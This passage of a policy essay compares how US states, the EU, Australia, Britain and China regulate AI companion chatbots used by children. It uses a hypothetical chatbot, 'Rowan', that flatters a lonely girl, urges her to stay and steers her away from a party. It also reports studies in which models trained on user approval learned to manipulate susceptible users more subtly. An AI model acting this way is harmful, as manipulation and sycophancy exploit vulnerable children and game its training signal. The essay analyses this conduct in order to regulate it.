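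Each violation could cost a company up to $250,000, up from $100,000 in the first version. The bill would also create criminal offences that apply to all chatbots, with fines of up to $250,000. A company would commit an offence if it offered a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the chatbot engaged minors in sexually explicit conduct or induced them to kill themselves, harm themselves or commit violence. Every chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human.

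The committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. More than 400 parents had written in support, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), and the mothers of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer attended the vote. Hawley has since demanded a full Senate vote, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act as heartbroken families say AI chatbots allegedly pushed*, but there are no reports that one has taken place. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported in November that senators had put a different child-safety bill, on victims' right to sue platforms, into an amendment to the annual defence bill. Unless both chambers pass the GUARD Act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

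### Character.AI after open-ended chat

Character.AI acted before any such law. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18, and it did so that autumn. Teenagers could keep their accounts, although Claypool calls the change a ban on users under 18. The company offered them guided formats instead, such as interactive stories in which the user steers the plot by choosing among options.

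This could have been a good test of the exclusion argument, since many teenagers lost their companions within weeks. Nobody seems to have published what happened to those teenagers. They may have felt better or spent more time with friends, but they may also have lied about their age or moved to another app.

The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The assets for sale include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The count of minors leaves out children who signed up as adults and does not show how many of those accounts were still active. The consent argument is stronger for the sale of these chats than for friendship, because a child who confided in a chatbot in 2024 could hardly have foreseen that an investor would bid for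 the conversation two years later.

### Where excluded children would go

One common objection to a ban is that children would move to worse services. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the think tank ITIF, argues that blanket bans were ineffective for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Children would certainly have alternatives. Claypool cites a count of 337 revenue-earning companion products worldwide, more than a third of them released in 2025. Large companies would probably obey a ban, but a small company abroad might ignore it and also have weaker safeguards.

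The objection that children will switch to another chatbot is stronger against one company acting alone than against a law. A teenager who lost access to Character.AI in 2025 could download a competitor the same evening, whereas the GUARD Act would apply to every competitor serving Americans. Some children would still get round the law, but a ban can reduce the number who start. Data on where Character.AI's teenagers went would help show how common switching is.

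Objections to a ban are harder to answer for children who have few other people to talk to. EFF, a digital-rights group, gives the example of a family that decides a chatbot could help an isolated teenager practise social interaction. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects that the bill gives parents no way to consent and makes no allowance for children's growing independence. In a survey by the British charity Internet Matters, which Claypool cites, 12% of children who used companions said they did so because they had nobody else to speak to, compared with 23% among vulnerable children.

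Claypool accepts that some lonely users may benefit, but argues that a substitute for human company can leave them more isolated by weakening their impulse to seek out people. This is plausible for a child who has people to turn to, such as the girl with a birthday invitation, but less so for River, another invented child in the Character.AI test, who is 14 and nonbinary and knows no other queer people in town.

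Ending existing relationships is also risky. Public Citizen warns lawmakers that children who rely on a companion may be in danger if they lose it overnight, and recommends a gradual wind-down with no new users. Some of the adults in Deng and colleagues' experiment also got worse after stopping. The GUARD Act takes effect 180 days after enactment, but then freezes every account at once. Its sponsors could add a wind-down period without weakening the ban.

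### Where an assistant becomes a companion

The GUARD Act defines a companion chatbot by how it behaves, so a company could not escape the definition by calling its product an assistant. But it is hard to decide how much warmth makes a chatbot a companion. On a narrow reading, the chatbot must keep up an affectionate relationship. On a broad reading, one sympathetic reply to a child who writes that she ate lunch alone might be enough, since that is arguably an emotional interaction involving an emotional disclosure. Many children confide in assistants, so the broad reading could shut minors out of ChatGPT and most of its rivals. The narrow reading might not cover ChatGPT, even though Adam Raine had confided in it.

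The bill exempts software that cannot respond outside a narrow purpose, so it seems unlikely to cover a chatbot that only does customer service, though EFF worries that it could if the chatbot sympathises with a frustrated customer. EFF's stronger argument is that a small developer unsure whether its product counts may block all minors, because penalties run up to $250,000 per violation. Large companies can instead try to influence the definition. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are seeking wording in state laws that would exempt some of their key products.

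Public Citizen's list of human-like features avoids part of this problem because it applies to all chatbots. A homework app that told a child "I'm always here for you" would probably break the rule, just as Character.AI would. But a law that lets children use chatbots without these features regulates how chatbots behave rather than simply keeping children off them. In October 2026, New York also chose to regulate behaviour, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

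## The case for letting children in under listed design rules

Most children already use chatbots, and supporters of design rules expect them to continue whatever the law says. They would let children in but ban a list of behaviours that make a child dependent, such as claiming a special bond or objecting when the child wants to leave. Rowan could still teach the girl French but could not tell her that nobody understood her better. The New York branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, took roughly this view when it backed the state's bill. It called chatbots "powerful learning supports" that need clear boundaries, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*.

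California came to this position after its governor rejected a near-ban. In 2025 the legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). His worry was reasonable, because nobody can guarantee that a language model will never produce a harmful reply. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, then proposed a ballot measure with OpenAI. Other child-safety groups objected to a company helping to write its own rules, and the partners put the measure on hold, but legislators built on its framework.

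JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the commission that studies technology for Virginia's legislature, makes the general case for regulating design rather than content. It traces the emotional risks to features such as sycophancy, human-like behaviour, prolonged conversations and weak ways of ending them, all of which can be found in general assistants as well as companion apps. It concedes that there is still little evidence that any one feature causes harm across the population. But it argues that legislators waited too long for such evidence on social media, while companies' voluntary promises achieved little. This is a fair argument for acting early, but with so little evidence, any list of forbidden behaviours is partly guesswork.

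### The first laws, from 2025

New York passed the first law on AI companions as part of its 2025 budget. Since November 2025, operators have had to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at least once a day and again in chats of more than three hours, as the New York State Senate explains.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a suicide protocol and to disclose that a chatbot is AI wherever a reasonable person might take it for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation,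 whichever is greater.

Either law would have allowed every message Rowan sent the girl. None of the messages mentions sex or suicide, and she already knows that Rowan is software. If she chats for forty minutes a night, she never triggers a three-hour reminder, no matter how many months she continues.

### Adam's Law in California

California's SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed the state's two chambers 39–0 and 64–4, according to the State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. They replace SB 243's three duties towards minors.

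The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on what the system can do. Eichen and Leong point out in *Adam's Law* (2026) that a chatbot can meet this definition even if nobody designed it for companionship, so the law probably covers some general assistants. Customer-service bots, some game characters and stand-alone voice assistants are exempt.

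An operator that lets children in must take "reasonable measures" to stop its chatbot from doing any of 14 things with a child. Five are rules about content or services, covering self-harm and violence, medical treatment, sexual material and advertising. The other nine concern the relationship. The chatbot must not:

- discourage the child from taking health or safety worries to a suitable adult
- discourage breaks, or suggest that the child needs to come back often
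- claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- ask for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- express romantic interest in the child
- claim to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support
- praise or flatter the child out of proportion to the context
- encourage the child to hide their use or get round parental controls

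The legislature added the clauses on romance, special understanding and emotional support after the Assembly committee analysed the bill in July. At the time of that analysis, two children's groups were asking for changes similar to New York's bill. A teachers' union also wanted a ban on simulating friendship, but the legislature did not adopt one, so a chatbot in California may still act as a child's friend, within limits.

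The operator must also set defaults that only a parent can change. These turn off push notifications and the memory of earlier conversations, and limit the child to one hour per session and two hours a day across all the operator's companion chatbots. A child without a linked parent account stays on these settings. Parents can relax any of them, or block access entirely for a child under 16. Rowan's message at half past nine would not have appeared on the girl's phone unless a parent had turned notifications on.

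The crisis protocol must refer children to a service such as a suicide hotline. When the operator concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert the parent whose account is linked or offer the child a quick way to reach a helpline. The July version went further and required the operator to notify linked parents within 12 hours whenever an account showed a substantial risk of any harm the law covers.

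Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Psychological harm counts only if it is severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child". This test could exclude the pattern Williams and colleagues found, in which a model behaves well with nearly everyone but exploits the susceptible 2%. Under the July version, operators had to consider children's known vulnerabilities and data from actual use, but the final text omits both.

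Independent auditors must check compliance by January 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million, probably including most makers of dedicated companion apps, are exempt until 2032. The public will see only a summary of each audit. Children who suffer actual harm can sue for damages, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress.

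### New York's second law

New York's legislature passed S9051B unanimously in early June, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses".

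It forbids operators to provide 12 "unsafe" features to minors. The chatbot must not suggest that it is human, is alive, has human emotions, or has a personal or professional relationship with the user. It may not flatter the user, offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals or ask unprompted questions about feelings. The list also bans sexual content, promoting self-harm, and encouraging users to isolate themselves or keep the chats secret. Another clause restricts the use of personal matters from earlier sessions. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when a young user abandons them. Brinsa also notes that every user gets the child's version until the operator establishes that they are an adult.

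The list covers nearly every feature that defines a companion app, so the law comes close to excluding minors from such apps while still letting them use AI for homework help. This may be why Common Sense Media supports it so strongly, despite advising that nobody under 18 use companions. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that it was "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country".

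The bill changed a good deal before its final version. The January version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have banned chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". It would also have let injured users sue, and courts would have presumed that a chatbot contributed when a user self-harmed after its encouragement. The Senate dropped all three provisions in May. The final version also holds only operators and those who control their compliance responsible, not developers, and it no longer bans the promotion of violence against others.

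| | California (Adam's Law) | New York (S9051B) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Main duties on 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Chatbots covered | Those that can meet social needs and keep up a relationship | Nearly all that generate their own replies |
| Duty on conduct | Take reasonable measures to prevent it | Do not provide the feature |
| Time limits and parental controls | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments and audits | Yes | No |
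| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional | $25,000 per violation |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents | The attorney general |

New York's attorney general can also ask a court to make a company give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it.

### The other states

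*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that states had passed by 1 September, just before Newsom signed Adam's Law. It covers the two 2025 laws and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. All 12 require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Ten add duties towards minors, generally including measures against sexual content, engagement tricks such as points or rewards, and emotional dependence. Most of these duties apply only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor.

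The laws differ most in coverage and strictness. Five states cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others cover a chatbot only if there are signs of a lasting relationship. Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion that is foreseeably "capable of" certain harmful interactions, which is close to the test in the bill that Newsom vetoed. Oregon requires clinical expertise to be used in deciding how a chatbot responds when a user keeps talking about suicide after receiving a hotline number. Washington forbids chatbots to claim to be human, even to adults.

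Enforcement may be weak everywhere. JCOTS points out that state attorneys general have few resources for this work and that no agency with technical expertise can clarify terms such as "reasonable efforts".

### One message under both laws

Suppose the girl is about to log off when Rowan writes, "I'm the only one who really gets you. You were amazing today. Don't go yet." Both new laws would probably cover this message, but for different reasons.

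| Sentence | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm the only one who really gets you." | Claims special understanding, and probably encourages emotional reliance | Implies a personal relationship, and may suggest human emotions |
| "You were amazing today." | Depends on what she did | Flattery, and probably a personal opinion, whatever she did |
| "Don't go yet." | Discourages a break | Probably an emotional appeal |

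The first sentence is the easiest case. It closely fits California's clause on special understanding, and New York does not allow a chatbot even to imply a personal relationship. A New York court might also read "the only one" as encouragement to self-isolate, though a single remark is weak support for that reading.

The compliment is acceptable in California if the girl has just got top marks in her French test, but probably not if she has only conjugated two verbs. A prosecutor would need the rest of the conversation to know which was the case. New York's clause has no such threshold, so even deserved praise might break it.

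New York's law is weaker on "Don't go yet" because none of its clauses deals specifically with leaving. Its engagement clause covers only outputs that put engagement above the chatbot's safety guardrails, so the attorney general would have to say which guardrail these three words overrode. The ban on emotional appeals fits better, but an operator could answer that the sentence mentions no emotion.

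In California, an operator breaks the law only if it fails to take reasonable measures, so the message alone would not decide the case. A company that had tested for such messages and missed this one could have a good defence. Logs showing the same reply to every tenth goodbye would be much stronger evidence against it. New York's law has no such defence, and it counts a feature as unsafe if the feature produces a listed output "at any point" in an interaction. The courts will have to decide whether one stray reply amounts to a feature.

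### Can a law define flattery?

Companies say the rules are too vague to comply with. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology firms, wrote to the New York legislature that a business cannot tell in advance which outputs count as flattery or simulated companionship. Its letter still quoted the January wording, which banned flattery only where the chatbot put it above the user's safety. The clause that became law has no such limit and doesn't define "flattery" or "sycophancy". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, also told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

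California's July version defined a reply as sycophantic if it validated the user's wishes with "the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", and banned such replies when they were likely to undermine the user's autonomy. A prosecutor would have had to prove the reply's purpose, or at least its effect on engagement. Industry groups called this subjective and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct instead. The final wording, "excessive praise or flattery", partly meets that request and is easier to judge from a transcript.

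But praise is only part of sycophancy, and perhaps not the worst part. The committee's own analysis cites a Stanford study of agreement, in which chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot also left participants less willing to repair a quarrel. If the girl complains about her mother and Rowan tells her she is right, California's clause may not apply, because Rowan has not praised her. New York's clause covers such replies, but it is vague, and companies complain about that.

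Regulators could set a maximum rate of inappropriate agreement, measured by a test like Bhattacharjee and colleagues'. This would be fairer to companies than arguing over single compliments. Neither law sets a maximum, although New York's attorney general can issue detailed rules.

### Tutors and general assistants

New York's definition covers ordinary assistants and probably most tutoring software. In its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, an employers' group in the state, warned that an AI tutor would break the law by writing "I think you did a great job on that answer". It added that poorer pupils who use such software in place of a private tutor would lose the most if companies withdrew it.

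Parts of the memo are out of date because it was written against an earlier version that included the pronoun ban and allowed private lawsuits. Its claim that "How can I help you today?" would count as a question about emotions also seems far-fetched. But the tutor's compliment does look like a personal opinion. The ban on implying a professional relationship could be even more awkward, since software that introduces itself as "your French tutor" may break it. The final version exempts chatbots that provide only "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance" and cannot respond on other topics. It is unclear whether a court would count French lessons as one of these.

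Supporters answer that the law covers general chatbots on purpose. Common Sense Media's fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) argues that children who start with schoolwork and then turn to personal topics are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. In the Australian survey, many assistant users had raised something personal, which supports the claim that children move from schoolwork to personal topics. The law also does not ban the tutors it covers, so Rowan could still correct the girl's verbs all evening.

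This is a good reason to cover tutors, but it hardly justifies stopping one from writing "well done". JCOTS suggests basing exemptions on a chatbot's structure instead. A state could exempt chatbots that do not let users resume earlier conversations, or that limit each session to three hours. A homework tool that started afresh each time could then praise children freely, because it could not use the praise to build a relationship.

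California's two-hour cap also creates a problem for schoolwork, because it appears to count homework done on any assistant the law covers. A teenager revising for exams could lift the cap only through a linked parent. TechNet, another industry group, objected to fixed time limits for a 17-year-old who uses a general assistant for school.

Companies may respond by excluding children. Under Adam's Law, an operator that does so only has to check ages and publish an outline of how it checks them, which is much cheaper than carrying out risk assessments, providing parental controls and complying with 14 conduct rules. CCIA predicts that New York's law will push minors towards foreign or underground services. Neither law has taken effect, so it is too early to know, but a law meant to let children use these products could exclude them from the more carefully designed ones.

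### What a list leaves out

Legislators can only ban the behaviours they have thought of, and these may not include hints like "I want to say one more thing", the kind that worked best in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. That sentence contains no flattery, emotion or claim to a relationship, so New York's list seems to miss it. California's ban on discouraging breaks might cover it, although the chatbot has not asked the user to stay.

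Training can lead a model to exploit such loopholes even if nobody at the company looks for them. If a developer rewards long conversations and penalises the listed phrases, the model will tend to learn whatever unlisted phrases keep children talking, much as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant shifted to subtler manipulation.

Both laws have some protection against this. New York's attorney general can add features that simulate companionship or deceive minors to the law's list without new legislation, although the Business Council complains that the rules for companies will then keep changing. California's risk assessment requires operators to look for severe harms beyond the 14 listed items. California also bans "dark patterns", design choices that impair a user's autonomy, but only in the menus for safety settings, not in the conversation itself. Its time limits and notification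 settings are harder to get round because they work however the chatbot phrases its goodbyes.

Some harmful replies contain nothing a list could sensibly ban. One example is Rowan's advice that the girl didn't have to go to the birthday party. New York's clause on self-isolation might cover this if read broadly. California's nearest clause protects only conversations with adults about health or safety. The advice is harmful mainly because Rowan had become the girl's main company over the previous weeks.

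## The case for a general duty not to exploit children

A list of forbidden phrases would probably miss Rowan's advice about the birthday party, so supporters of a general duty would stop trying to name every harmful behaviour in advance. Some want operators to owe children a duty of care, while others would forbid companies to exploit a child's age by any technique. Under either rule, the company would have to look for new harmful tactics itself, which it can do better than a legislature because it has the logs.

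If the girl's parents complained under a duty of care, a court would consider what Rowan's operator could have known and what it did about it. Since Williams and colleagues' experiments, a company that trains a model on user approval can foresee that the model may learn to exploit a few susceptible users. Reasonable steps might include testing the chatbot on simulated children over several weeks of conversation, or checking whether children who mention loneliness start seeing their friends less. A company that took no such steps would struggle to defend the advice about the party, even though no statute specifically covers such advice.

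### The argument from power

Fraser and colleagues make the fullest case for a general duty not to exploit children. They compare Australia's industry code, the first New York and California laws, and the measures OpenAI adopted voluntarily in 2025. They sort these into three kinds. "Locks and blocks" keep children out or filter what the chatbot produces, relational measures deal with unhealthy patterns between user and chatbot, and accountability measures let outsiders check on the company.

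| | Locks and blocks | Relational measures | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian code | Age checks or content filters, depending on risk | Hardly any | Complaints system, annual reports, safety staff |
| New York and California laws of 2025 | Suicide protocols, no age checks | Reminders that the chatbot is not human | Mainly lawsuits |
| OpenAI's own measures | Age prediction and content filters | Moving distressed users to a less emotive model, alerting parents | Hardly any from outside |

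Each regime lacks something that another has. Australia can demand reports and fine companies, but its code barely covers the relationship between the child and the chatbot. OpenAI did the most about the relationship and treats emotional reliance on the chatbot as a warning sign, but nobody outside the company can enforce its promises or see how well they work. The two states did little about the relationship beyond requiring reminders, though newer American laws have since gone further.

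Fraser and colleagues would not be satisfied even by a regime with all three kinds of measure, because it would still treat each harm as a separate defect. They think the harms come from the operator's power. A company that supplies many people's confidant controls that intimacy and can use it to control what they do. It keeps the revenue from long conversations, while families and public services deal with the consequences if a child withdraws from her friends. Fraser and colleagues compare this to pollution, which can also happen without malice. They add that many branches of law, from employment law to equity, impose obligations on powerful parties that benefit from other people's reliance. On this view, Rowan's operator would owe the girl care because it profits from her reliance, even before anyone has proved that a particular feature harmed her.

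The proposed duty has two parts. Operators would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and they would have to act in users' best interests. The second is much more demanding. A company could prevent serious harm and still send the half-past-nine message to bring a child back, but it could hardly claim the message was in her best interests if she was doing her homework.

One weakness of the argument from power is that a company can have power over someone without misusing it. Fraser and colleagues accept that companions often complement human relationships and that the known tragedies do not show that companions generally cause harm. This is not a serious problem for a duty limited to foreseeable harm, which poses little risk to a company whose chatbot does no harm. A duty to serve users' best interests is harder to justify on the same evidence, at least for adults. It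 is easier to justify for children, since the law already expects teachers and doctors to put a child's interests before their own.

### The European ban on exploiting age

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to *The AI Act explained*, a guide by the law firm Holla, the ban applies only if the system also aims to distort behaviour significantly or has that effect, and the distortion causes substantial harm or is likely to. A regulator has to prove all of these conditions. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

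*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission reads these terms. Much of the explanation concerns the neighbouring ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), but most of the reasoning should carry over because both bans require distorted behaviour and significant harm. The guidelines aren't binding, as *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out. Suppose a regulator used them to bring a case about Rowan.

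The regulator would start with exploitation. The Act's list includes age but not loneliness, so the operator could argue that Rowan used the girl's loneliness, not her age, and that anyone who changes schools might be lonely. The regulator could answer that a twelve-year-old is less able than an adult to see why a friendly program might keep her at home. Test accounts could show whether Rowan clings more to users who write like children. If it clings to everyone equally, the regulator would need evidence that children give in more easily than adults, but the main experiments so far have used adults.

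The operator could not avoid responsibility simply by saying that nobody had planned any of this. The European Commission says that the ban on manipulation can apply regardless of what the provider intended. It says a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because such techniques "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. Williams and colleagues demonstrated the second of these. But the Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company has taken appropriate preventive measures. In practice, a regulator would therefore also have to examine how careful the company had been, much as a court would under a duty of care.

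The next requirement is distortion of behaviour, which the Commission takes to mean a substantial impact rather than a minor influence. The extra minute or so that the most effective tactic gained in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment would surely count as minor. A girl who gives up a party, stops confiding in her mother and spends every evening with a chatbot has changed her behaviour much more. But it is hard to show that Rowan caused the change, because she was nervous about the party anyway and nobody can tell from her chat history what she would have done without the chatbot.

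The regulator needs to show only a plausible causal link, without reconstructing the child's life, and the effects need not have fully materialised. The best evidence may come from the operator's own experiments. If the operator sent evening messages to a random half of its young users, comparing the two halves would show the messages' average effect. But averages can mislead, because a model that exploits only 2% of children would barely change them. Where manipulation is closely tailored, the Commission allows authorities to consider its effect on specific individuals.

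Significant harm would be the hardest to prove. Under the guidelines, it includes psychological harm, which may build up over time and not be apparent at first. One of their examples is a companionship app that imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions. But the guidelines also state that such harm is difficult to measure and that authorities must judge its severity case by case. One missed party would not be enough, but a year in which the girl lost her friends and became depressed might be, if clinicians' evidence or studies of similar children linked the decline to the chatbot.

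So the ban could cover a relationship that lasts for months, but probably not the six weeks with Rowan. The Commission says that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the highest fines. Enforcement is also "highly fragmented and decentralized", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, although anyone who suspects a violation can complain to a national authority. The children's rights group 5Rights helped to shape the guidelines and celebrated when the ban took effect. Its headline, *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*, is right about the principle but leaves out how much a regulator must prove.

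### Broader duties in Europe

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, comes closer to a duty of care. Article 28 requires platforms open to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures for "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Nobody has to prove that a child's behaviour was distorted or that the child was harmed. In July 2025, the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on this duty, which include safeguards on certain AI features (European Commission, 2026).

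The duty is too narrow because it applies only to online platforms, which the law defines as services that store what users provide and disseminate it to the public. An AI character inside a social network may be covered because the network is. Rowan talks to one child in private and publishes nothing, so the duty probably does not apply to it. Small companies are also exempt.

The European Commission tried to close this gap in September 2026 with the EU KIDS Act. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* explains that the law would stop children under 15 from opening accounts on their own on certain social networks and video-sharing services. The law would regulate chatbots mainly through rules on their design. A European Parliament committee had asked for more in October 2025, when it voted 32 to 5 for a minimum age of 16 for using social media and AI companions without parental consent, according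 to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

Under Article 14 of the proposal, companies would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh notes that this applies to general chatbots as well as companions (*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, 2026). Companies would also have to assess the risks before release, and all but very small companies would have to keep monitoring those risks afterwards. By default, companies could not reuse what a child said in earlier sessions except for safety. A chatbot inside a social network or a game could not switch itself on or take a prominent place.

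This wording suits Rowan's case much better than the AI Act does. A regulator would have to show that the design was likely to create dependence, but not that the girl had suffered significant harm. Many children could be affected. In a French survey reported in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026), 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it.

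But it is unclear when attachment becomes dependence, and Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Article 14 does not go that far, since a child could still confide in a chatbot and find comfort in it. Nor does Article 14 explicitly address how companies train their models, although training can make a chatbot clingy.

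The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would add a general rule for consumer services. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a ban on online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", whatever the company's business model. The Commission could add new patterns to a blacklist without a new law, which would help it address tactics nobody has thought of yet. It could also fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most widespread infringements.

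The proposal's definition of vulnerability includes age and any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A bereaved adult might qualify under this wording. The girl qualifies by her age, so nobody would have to decide whether eating lunch alone is a grave enough circumstance. It is less certain that a conversation counts as an interface, or that the rules will work for a child who gives an agent her evenings but no money. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from AI agents. Neither the proposal nor the KIDS Act is law yet, and Parliament and the member states can still change both.

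### Australia, Britain and China

Australia regulates companion chatbots through codes that the industry drafts and eSafety approves and enforces. The code covering them took effect on 9 March 2026. An operator must assess how likely its system is to produce restricted material, such as pornography or encouragement to self-harm. It must check ages if the risk is high, and can choose between age checks and safeguards against such material if the risk is medium. Fraser and colleagues put the maximum penalty at 49.9 million Australian dollars. They consider Australia's arrangement the most balanced of those they studied.

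The code also applies to services that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These services must hold their customers to Australian law, which gives eSafety some leverage over small developers it could not easily reach directly. This partly addresses the worry that children will move to obscure apps.

eSafety had plenty to enforce. It examined Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, and its report of March 2026 found that they lacked meaningful age checks and did not adequately protect children from sexually explicit content. They also failed to direct users who raised suicide or self-harm to human support, according to UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney. Those are failures of locks and blocks, which the code is well suited to deal with. Rowan produces no restricted material, so its operator might conclude that the risk was low and that the code required little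 of it. eSafety itself lists dependency and social withdrawal among the dangers of AI companions. Fraser and colleagues suggest that it could use its guidance on risk assessments to make companies look for them.

Britain's Online Safety Act left a gap for chatbots that talk to one user at a time, because Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users encounter each other's content. In February 2026 the government announced that it would "shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content, as UTS reports. In March it opened a consultation that also considered limits on risky features. Extending the illegal-content duties would matter for a chatbot that encourages suicide, but would make no difference to Rowan, because none of its messages is illegal.

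In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like interactive AI that addressed dependence. The draft barred companies from making it a design goal to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or induce dependence. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. Companies would also have to assess how dependent users were and intervene when they found addiction or extreme emotion. The final text may differ. A ban on design goals alone would miss a company like Rowan's operator, which only wanted children to enjoy practising French, but the duty to detect dependence would cover it. That duty would also require the company to monitor each child's emotional state closely, which would produce the kind of knowledge a model needs to exploit the child.

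### Vague duties and cautious companies

Companies object that they cannot comply with a duty if they don't know what it requires. A developer can test whether its chatbot claims to be human much more easily than whether a warm reply will contribute to dependence six months later. As with the American laws, large fines may lead a company to make its chatbot cold or to stop serving minors. Ambrose prefers targeted safeguards against documented harms, along with transparency and better tools for parents.

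Fraser and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that courts have long applied open standards such as reasonableness, which would also limit the new duty. Regulators and companies could work out detailed guidance together and revise it as products change, but a company that followed all of it could still be liable. Fraser and colleagues insist on this because of what happened in Britain, where pressure for clarity narrowed a plan for a broad duty of care for online platforms. Parliament eventually passed fairly specific rules, which protect companies that follow them from liability.

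Their reply leaves companies with some of the uncertainty they complain about. A legislature could reduce it by presuming that a company following the guidance has met its duty, unless the company's own data show that children are being harmed. Rowan's operator would then know what to test before release, but it could not ignore a finding that lonely children were dropping their friends, even if it had followed the guidance.

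A duty of care could also discourage companies from cutting children off too abruptly. When OpenAI and Replika made their chatbots less intimate, some users felt a loss, and Fraser and colleagues criticise operators for making such changes without proper notice. If a company owes a duty of care to a child who already depends on its chatbot, closing her account overnight could breach that duty. The duty would not help children who never had an account, because a company that refuses to serve minors from the start owes them nothing.

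## The case against mandatory age checks and conversation rules

Bans, lists of forbidden behaviour and duties of care all give the state some say over who may talk to a chatbot or how it may reply. Opponents mostly accept that some chatbots have harmed children, but they object that these laws compromise adults' privacy, restrict lawful conversation or take decisions away from families. Some of their arguments conflict. For instance, a parent's right to supervise a child's chats is hard to reconcile with the child's interest in keeping them private.

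### Adults who would have to identify themselves

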